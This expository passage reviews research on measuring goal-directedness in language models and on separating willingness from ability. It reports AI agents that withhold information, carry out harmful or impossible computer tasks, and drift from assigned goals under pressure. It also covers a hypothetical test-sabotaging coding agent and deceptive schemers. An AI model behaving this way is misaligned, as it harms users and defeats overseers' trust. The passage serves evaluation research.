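In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separate willingness from ability by taking over part of the task. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information, and each needs pieces from the others to complete its own tasks. A copy loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps the information, but it gains nothing for itself. Every copy is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks for what it needs and always answers requests completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

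In one version, the environment sends every request, so the models have to decide whether to reply. In another, it answers every request, so the models only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The results below are percentages of what the simple program achieves.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
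| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

OpenAI's o3 did nearly as well as possible when it no longer had to rely on other copies' replies, so it evidently could ask for information and complete tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it failed in normal play because the copies withheld information from one another. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when replies were guaranteed, which indicates a lack of ability.

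The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In normal play, it sent truthful replies equal to about 95% of the requests it received, but its performance fell by two thirds when the environment made the requests. The environment requests every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have struggled with the volume. Its low score with automated requests may therefore reflect limited ability as well as unwillingness.

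Paying a small bonus for each truthful reply substantially improved the performance of the models that had been withholding information. A bonus doesn't make replying easier, so those models had apparently been able to reply truthfully all along. Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit helped the models that lacked ability more, roughly doubling their performance.

### A language model in a grid

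Arghal and colleagues looked for the same distinction in gpt-oss-20b, using both its behaviour and its internal activations. When the model could see the whole grid, on average 97% of its moves were optimal in 7-by-7 grids and 79% in 15-by-15 grids. All its moves were optimal in grids without walls, compared with 67% in the most maze-like grids. The goal was the same throughout, so these drops look like a limit of ability.

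The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by rotating, reflecting or transposing each one, or by swapping the starting square and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure. A model that simply tended to move up or right would have done much worse on some of the altered grids.

Even when there was no door to open, the model picked up a key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because the model reached the goal in every run of a harder version of the task, in which it needed a key to open a door. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

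The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal and a random move in an open grid has about a 50% chance of ending closer to any given square.

### What the internal evidence added

A model that misjudges where the goal is may make a wrong move while trying to get there. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. Their best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 76% in 11-by-11 grids. The probes placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but were poor at identifying walls.

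For every move, the researchers worked out the best action on the map the probe had recovered. Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but 58% needs a baseline. On most maps, one or two of the four moves are optimal, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make perhaps a quarter to a half of its wrong moves look right. The observed figure was 88% in grids with few walls, where the model seldom made mistakes, and only 37% in the most maze-like grids, where it made the most. Errors in the recovered map could also come from the probe rather than the model. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered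 map.

The model's activations also contained information about its future moves. A probe predicted the next move 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using those from before and 25% by chance. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning were more useful, although the probe got all five moves right only 7% of the time (chance is 0.1%). This is evidence that the model had a rough plan, which its moves alone could not show.

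The study is weaker evidence that the plan caused the moves. Altering activations in a single layer, at the positions where the researchers' probes had found this information, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers edited all the layers at once, either at the grid squares in the prompt or just before the model answered.

Ability was an even bigger problem when part of the grid was hidden. Both gpt-oss-20b and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Arghal and colleagues left those grids out of the main study because they couldn't distinguish such failures from a lack of goal-directedness.

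### Goal drift

A model may use its abilities fully at first but stop serving its goal later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift*. They had language models manage an investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. They then used news stories and emails to press the models towards a competing goal, such as profit, without directly telling them to change.

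The score for drift through actions is the share of the available budget that the model invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. Negative differences count as zero. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. Comparing the model with itself accounts for a limited ability to pick suitable stocks, but not for difficulty in dealing with the messages.

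With a prompt that only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. On the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so low ability alone does not explain the drift. Adding to the prompt that profit was the "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. Some models may therefore have read the stakeholders' emails as legitimate guidance about the fund's goals, which would be more a misunderstanding of the goal than a failure to pursue it.

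In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction, the extra share of the final portfolio that the model leaves in stocks it should have sold. This was consistently larger than drift through actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested its new money correctly in all 240 runs of these tests, including ones in which it had pursued profit for more than 90,000 tokens. But GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

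To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

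*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a strong prompt, the models barely drifted over 30 steps of pressure, except for the older GPT-4o mini. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal.

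In the version with a temporary goal, the models had to cut emissions for a while and then return to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered after inheriting a run with the longer emissions phase. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift rather than inability, because the prompt explicitly covered existing holdings and the same models had recovered completely in other settings.

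They also built a simulated emergency room in which the model's assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the model to go by medical need. Most of the newer models drifted very little, meaning they kept putting insurance ahead of urgent need while patients died.

### Pursuing the task regardless of context

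In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) study *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue the user's request whether or not it is safe, sensible or possible. They tested *computer-use agents* (models that operate a desktop computer) on 90 tasks. Thirty of the tasks had instructions that were harmful only in context, such as posting the contents of a file that contained a death threat. Another 30 left out important details, and the last 30 were contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone access to them.

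A second language model judged whether the agent intended to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded. Scoring the two separately is a simple way to distinguish willingness from ability. Averaged over nine models, agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%.

| Model | Intended | Completed | Completed, as a share of intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
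| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

Llama-3.2-11B tried to do the wrong thing more often than Claude Opus 4 but usually failed, so counting only completed actions would make it look like the safest model here.

The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% does not estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The judge agreed with human labels 94% of the time on a sample of 48 runs, and its errors about intention were all false alarms.

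Some of these failures may still reflect a lack of ability. An agent that posts a threat without considering the message's content may not have understood the situation. Excessive pursuit is clearest when the agent recognises the problem and continues anyway. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to create a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk, noted that this was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had requested it. Another agent, using o4-mini, recommended a safer file permission and then set the unsafe one.

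Other failures look like too little goal-directedness. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder containing two scripts. Agents often chose a script by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. Shayegani and colleagues treat this as blind pursuit of the task. On Everitt and colleagues' definition, it resembles building a tower after a single measurement, because the agent could have read the scripts first and didn't. Which interpretation fits depends on whether the goal is to run a script or to have a tidy folder, and an evaluator has to decide this before scoring the agent.

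Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model of success that allows for both too much and too little of a tendency. More ability always helps, but a tendency helps only within a certain range. If θ is the strength of the tendency and the range runs from *l* to *u*, the probability of success is

P = *A* σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

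where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and *A* makes the probability 1 in the middle. With a range from −3 to 1 and their standard settings, success is certain at −1, about 54% likely at 1 and about 4% likely at 3. They tested four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions without knowing the answer, on tasks easy enough that ability hardly mattered. Estimates of tendency and ability together predicted performance better than either did alone. They didn't test goal-directedness, but the model would suit it, since an agent may give up on a task too early or press on when it should stop.

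Instructions can move agents along this range. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause and reflect on the context before each step, the rate of undesirable intentions fell from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4. Other models improved less, and Qwen2.5-7B became slightly worse. The problem persisted in later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, showed some increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to affect its decision to release the model.

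## Consistency of choices and errors as evidence of a goal

Most of the measures so far require the observer to know what a system's actions lead to. MEG, for example, needs the probability of each next state, which is hard to work out for a language model that browses the internet or edits a company's code. Some researchers look for consistency instead. A system with a stable goal should rank outcomes consistently, and if that goal is wrong, it should keep erring in the same direction. Checking this requires many answers from the same system, but no model of its environment.

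### Fitting a utility function to choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a language model two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

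To these answers they fitted a *random-utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

Suppose a language model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over $10 also 84% of the time. If each outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5, the mean utilities in each pair must be 1 apart, because Φ(1) = 0.84. The fitted utilities therefore predict that the model will choose the horse over $10 about 98% of the time, since Φ(2) = 0.98. The model's choices could contradict this prediction, but not a reward function invented to match every action. The score is the share of held-out choices that the fitted utilities predict correctly.

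The researchers tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy rose steadily with model scale. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between the options in each pair.

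The utility that larger models assigned to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. Another test used 20 small scenarios in which starting situations led to good or bad outcomes with different probabilities. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a situation that leads to the good outcome with probability 0.7 should be worth 0.7, and larger models' utilities came closer to fitting this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion. This is some evidence that the models rank situations by their likely consequences.

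Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and that some of the values are disturbing. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### A ranking is not yet a goal

Comparing rooms two at a time with a thermometer will rank them by warmth without a cycle, but the thermometer isn't trying to make rooms warm. A language model's answers can also be consistent without reflecting a goal. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 US cities by population, and also to compare isotopes, jokes and people in moral dilemmas. A single ordering best described two Gemma models' answers about cities, but this gives no reason to infer that the models want cities to be large. Mazeika and colleagues used the word "prefer"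 in their question, so their ranking is about value instead of size, but a model could still be reporting a judgement that it would never act on.

Chawla and colleagues' main finding is that a single ranking often fails to describe a model's choices. If choices come from one ranking plus equal random noise, a model that chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* at least half the time should choose *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The models broke this rule far more than chance would allow, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should kill, gpt-oss-20b chose to kill a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured killing the old woman over the athlete.

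In many cases, the researchers got better predictions by assuming that a model has several orderings and draws one at random for each answer. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five orderings. Gemma 4 31B needed only one on the dilemmas but about three on the jokes.

This evidence counts less against *Utility Engineering* than it first seems to. *Utility Engineering* lets each outcome's utility have its own variance, so its utility model can break the rule without any cycle. If an AI system's utility for *x* is much more variable than its utilities for *y* and *z*, it might choose *x* over *y* 60% of the time, *y* over *z* 84% of the time, and *x* over *z* only 69% of the time. Only cycles, like the one involving the athlete, are incompatible with both versions. The choice of outcomes also affects how many cycles appear. A list that runs from receiving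 a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth contains many easy comparisons, which produce few cycles, whereas the moral dilemmas compare people who differ in a few traits.

### Wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompts affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

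A high correlation shows that the ranking barely changed, but the exchange rates between lives depend on much finer differences. The researchers fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* people from each country. If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by Δ*b*, saving one person from the country with the higher *b* has the same utility as saving exp(Δ*b*/*a*) people from the other. A rate of ten to one requires a Δ*b* of about 2.3*a*. If a new wording halved this difference, the rate would fall to about three to one, but the countries would stay in the same order.

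The question is also ambiguous about whether the outcome the model rejects could still happen. A model may treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, rather than decide who lives.

The order of the options has a larger effect than the wording. For some pairs, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever outcome is listed there. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 preference. Their example of a choice between a car and a sum of money supports this. GPT-4o always answered "A" when the sum was $3,000, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging also helped the utilities predict held-out choices in a wide range of models.

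Indifference seems less likely to explain some later results. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a prompt rarely changed the outcome, but reordering a multiple-choice list substantially changed which options all six tested models chose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinions. The models' agreement with the opinions changed with the mixture, but in most cases reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of that change. These models may have partly learned which position to choose instead of which opinion to hold, and averaging results over different orders would hide this.

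*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) finds that trivial changes to a survey's format often shift models' answers by more than the differences between human cultures. An evaluator can get a stable number by averaging over many formats, but a model in use receives one format at a time, and its behaviour with that format may differ from the average.

### Do the preferences guide action?

Mazeika and colleagues tried to connect the utilities to behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are several paintings to choose from, but both the utilities and the choices come from answers to hypothetical questions.

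Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a stricter test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the utility fitting with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. Three of the four topics involved numbers of lives saved, so some of this accuracy may come from a simple preference for larger numbers. Accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which didn't involve quantities.

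The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high in half of the prompts and low in the other half. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prompts. In other versions, the researchers changed the prompt in ways unrelated to the model's ranking.

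| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is not significantly different from chance, and larger gaps in utility made no difference. The models were able to write better, since they did when urged to. But they wrote no better even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with a prompt that had no stakes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other contexts.

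The harmful causes complicate this a little. Zhou and Ackerman picked them without using the fitted rankings, but most models would presumably rank them near the bottom, and the models wrote worse work for them. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose these causes, so the drop in quality may be a learned response to a type of request. It still shows that the models took some account of what the sponsor would fund.

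How well preferences predict behaviour also depends on the type of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A preference may therefore influence a decision about the preferred thing itself without making the model work harder to obtain it. Convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources, depend on preferences having this second effect.

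Choices with consequences may be a better source of utilities than direct questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates preferences from choices between actions with uncertain results, and finds that these estimates describe later actions substantially better than stated preferences do. But utilities from one kind of task may not transfer to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences estimated from dedicated questions did not consistently account for how models played strategic games. Models with similar priorities could act differently because they differed in planning, consistency or how they reacted to earlier moves.

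### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the *hot mess theory*, the idea that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, tests a version of this theory by giving a model the same question many times and dividing its error into *bias*, which comes from repeating the same mistake, and *variance*, which comes from inconsistency between attempts.

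On a multiple-choice question, let *f* be the probabilities that the model gives the options on one attempt, and let *y* give probability 1 to the correct answer. The average *f̄* is the geometric mean of each option's probabilities over all attempts, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. Then

E[−ln *f*(correct)] = D(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[D(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

error = bias² + variance

where D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities *q* are from *p*. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when every error is a repeated one, to 1, when every error comes from inconsistency.

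Suppose the options are A, B, C and D, and A is correct. A consistent model gives A a probability of 0.25 and B a probability of 0.75 on every attempt. An inconsistent model also gives A 0.25 every time, but puts the other 0.75 on a single wrong option that varies between attempts, with B, C and D equally likely. Both have an error of −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats.

The stubborn model's average is the same as each of its attempts, so its variance is zero. The erratic model gives each wrong option a probability of zero on some attempts, which makes that option's geometric mean zero. Its average therefore puts all the probability on A, so its bias is zero.

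| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |

With squared errors and an ordinary average, the stubborn model would still score 0, but the erratic one would score only 1/3, because its average would give each option 0.25. Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with three error formulas, but scores from different formulas can't be compared.

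### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a task's unit tests the model's code passed and compared this with passing all of them.

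When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and task. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that such experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent than those with less, although about equally accurate.

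This comparison can't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that becomes confused may both reason for longer and give an unusual answer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length by itself is not the cause. Averaging the answers from several attempts also reduced error-incoherence, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. An agent can seldom use this method when its actions can't be undone.

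As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. With Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

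A member of the research team replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons show a clear rise with intelligence. But one is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans by intelligence and coherence, and the other used small networks trained to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple mathematical function. For ordinary language models, the evidence on scale is mixed.

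### Does inconsistent failure rule out a misaligned goal?

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. An objection in the LessWrong critique is that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. If the variance is 0.001 and the bias term is 0.000001, the score is 99.9%, yet the model almost never fails. Such a model could be extremely capable, and the score would not measure how much harm it could do to people.

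In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the team member replied that this would still be a better position, because any goal the model pursued against its training would probably differ between copies and over time. The team also accepted that the word "incoherence" had misled readers, and they suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the earlier abstract had "incoherence". The team also agreed that their blog post overstated the implications, and they revised it.

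Sohl-Dickstein's own account also allows an incoherent system to be powerful. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an invented scale, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 30, and would outperform a system with a capability of 20 that applies all of it coherently.

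The score can also miss a consistent goal, because bias is measured against a chosen target. Suppose a coding agent wants its user's software to fail and breaks one of ten unit tests, chosen at random, on each attempt. Each test passes 90% of the time, so its bias term is 0.1² = 0.01, its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total error, is 90%. An agent that always broke the same test would have the same total error across the ten tests but score 0, even though both agents sabotage the software every time. If the observer recorded only the number of failed tests, the first agent would also score 0. Similarly, someone who recorded only the finger movements of Dennett's stockbroker would miss that many different movements could place the same order.

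Low error-incoherence is no better evidence of a goal. A model that learned a wrong date from its training data will repeat it on every attempt, even if it has no goal. The critique similarly points out that, among the networks trained to imitate an algorithm, the smaller ones had more bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. A capability-conditioned score would try to separate these two causes of bias.

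The critique also argues that the paper assumes away *deceptive schemers*, systems that hide a misaligned goal until they can act on it. The team member replied that a schemer fits the framework because it consistently achieves an outcome nobody intended, which the framework counts as bias. This is right if the tasks give the schemer a reason to act on its goal. On a chemistry exam, it might try its best and make the same scattered mistakes as any other model, which would give it a high score for inconsistency.

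Safety questions are more relevant here, but bias could not be calculated when models answered them in their own words, because there was no correct answer to compare with. Hägele and colleagues instead converted the answers to numerical vectors that represent their meaning and measured how much the vectors varied. The variation increased with reasoning length. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. This is evidence against a fixed stated view on disconnection, but Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that what a model says it prefers may be a poor guide to what it will work towards.

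The paper is more cautious about goals that developers instil by mistake. It divides bias into two parts: how far the model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in the tasks they tested. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect this part to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the mistaken objective more accurately and consistently.

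## How far the score depends on the observer's choices

For every measure so far, the observer has to supply something, such as a set of goals, a baseline or a list of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and claim that anyone who measures it must first choose a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the system doesn't supply.

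Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 account of agency. In that account, an agent has a boundary between it and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does to serve them. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives a similar list: perception, action and goal-directedness, in something that sits inside a larger system. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can't check any of the four properties in the 2009 account without making an arbitrary choice. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

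### Where the system ends

Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may count as part of the person using it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, a program that plays a video game often shrinks the screen image before its neural network processes it, and an observer can count the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that standard quantities, such as the value of the best action, can differ between the two descriptions.

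The score can also depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Suppose a robot's controller always gives the right command for reaching the charger, left or right, but a loose gear reverses one command in five. If the observer treats the controller as the system, its choices are the commands, and its MEG score (how much better than chance a goal predicts them) is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. If the observer treats the whole robot as the system, its choices are the movements, and the score is 0.19 nats.

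These scores don't conflict, because one describes a controller that never errs and the other describes a machine that often errs. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that choosing a boundary may just mean choosing which system to ask about, but reply that their argument also relies on the other three properties.

Jiang's work provides another objection, which is that dependence on the boundary between learner and environment can be a flaw in a particular analysis. Moving the boundary doesn't change what a learning algorithm does. Suppose a learner has one available action and faces two equally common situations. The action gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, and the learner estimates 0.5 in both. If whatever makes the situations indistinguishable counts as part of the environment, the estimate is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees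 an average reward of 0.5. If it counts as part of the learner, the estimate is wrong in both situations, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5. Jiang proved a different theorem that guarantees 0.5 either way, because it relies only on averages over data the learner could encounter.

### What counts as its own action

Abel and colleagues use a causal test from Kenton and colleagues to distinguish things that are the source of their own movement, such as a bird flapping its wings, from things that are not, such as a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. The test checks for decision rules that change when the effects of actions change. Its result depends on which variables the observer includes.

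Kenton and colleagues also hold that the result depends on which variables the observer includes. In their thermometer example, leaving out one variable changed which of the others counted as the decision or the goal.

The result also depends on how detailed the diagram is. In an *actor-critic* system, a *critic* predicts the reward for each action and an *actor* uses those predictions to choose an action. If the diagram includes both, the test identifies the actor as an agent pursuing high predicted rewards from the critic, and the critic as a second agent pursuing accurate predictions. A diagram with fewer variables contains a single agent with a reason to influence the world and its reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

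A third diagram treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism. An observer using it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. The experiments in the causal test reveal the mistake because the actor's rule also responds to changes. So once the observer has chosen the variables, it is an empirical question which of them are decisions.

Abel and colleagues also claim that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent while another refutes its presence. In the clearest cases, the second choice leaves something out. If a diagram includes a mouse's movements but neither its position nor the cheese, the test finds no agent, because the diagram contains nothing for the mouse to respond to. Failing to find an agent in this diagram does not show that the mouse isn't one.

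### Which goals are meaningful

Abel and colleagues point out that an observer can say a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. To rule out such goals, the observer needs a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

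However, a choice that requires a principle need not be arbitrary. If assuming a goal predicts a system's behaviour no better than assuming a fixed habit, anyone interested in prediction can drop the goal and lose nothing. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a way to choose between frames. The score would still depend partly on the observer, because a gain in prediction is always measured against some alternative that the observer has to choose.

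Another option is to require that goals belong to the system in a stronger sense. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* mentions definitions that require a goal to be in the agent's own interest. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that observers who ascribe agency from outside may reach different conclusions depending on the level of agency they assume. It offers a formal account of self-determining agency instead. These approaches would exclude the rock's supposed goal, but an observer would still have to decide what counts as a robot's interest, or as a robot determining its own actions.

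### What counts as adapting

Suppose a robot turns left at a red light and right at a green one. One observer may call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, while another may say it follows a fixed rule because it always does the same thing at the same light. Abel and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts. They quote a 1963 paper by Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it adapts to.

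Zadeh's remark also suggests a solution, which is to specify the change. For example, observers who agree on how long to wait and whether retraining counts will also agree on whether a robot alters its rule after someone swaps its motor wires.

Abel and colleagues establish that measuring agency requires choices, but their premises give much less support to the claim that these choices are arbitrary, because some choices are mistaken, some are uninformative, and others answer a different question.

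### Too many variables or too few

The observer chooses MEG's target variables, and a bad choice can produce almost any score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy can get the maximum score if the target is its own actions.

Suppose a language model always outputs the most probable of 50,000 tokens. If a goal may depend on the prompt and the model's own text, one possible goal is to write exactly what the model writes. Each token then adds ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, to the score, so a reply of 100 tokens scores about 1,082 nats whether it is a proof or gibberish. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the score is lower, but it still measures only how predictable the text is. A more informative target would be something the text affects, such as whether the user's program runs.

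Leaving out the true target has the opposite effect. Suppose a content recommender repeatedly chooses between two articles that are equally likely to get a click, and always picks the one that will make the reader's opinions more extreme. If the only target is clicks, it scores zero, because its choices don't affect the chance of a click. If the target is the reader's opinions, it scores 0.69 nats per choice.

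If this example were changed so that the more extreme article was always slightly more likely to get a click, the recommender would also score 0.69 per choice for clicks, because MEG does not depend on how much utility is at stake. The observer would then correctly conclude that the system was strongly goal-directed but might name the wrong goal.

Adding a target variable can never lower the score, because the observer can still consider every earlier goal. An observer worried about missing the real target therefore has a reason to keep adding variables. But once the variables describe the world in enough detail, the system's actions can be inferred from them, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

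### Coarse and fine variables

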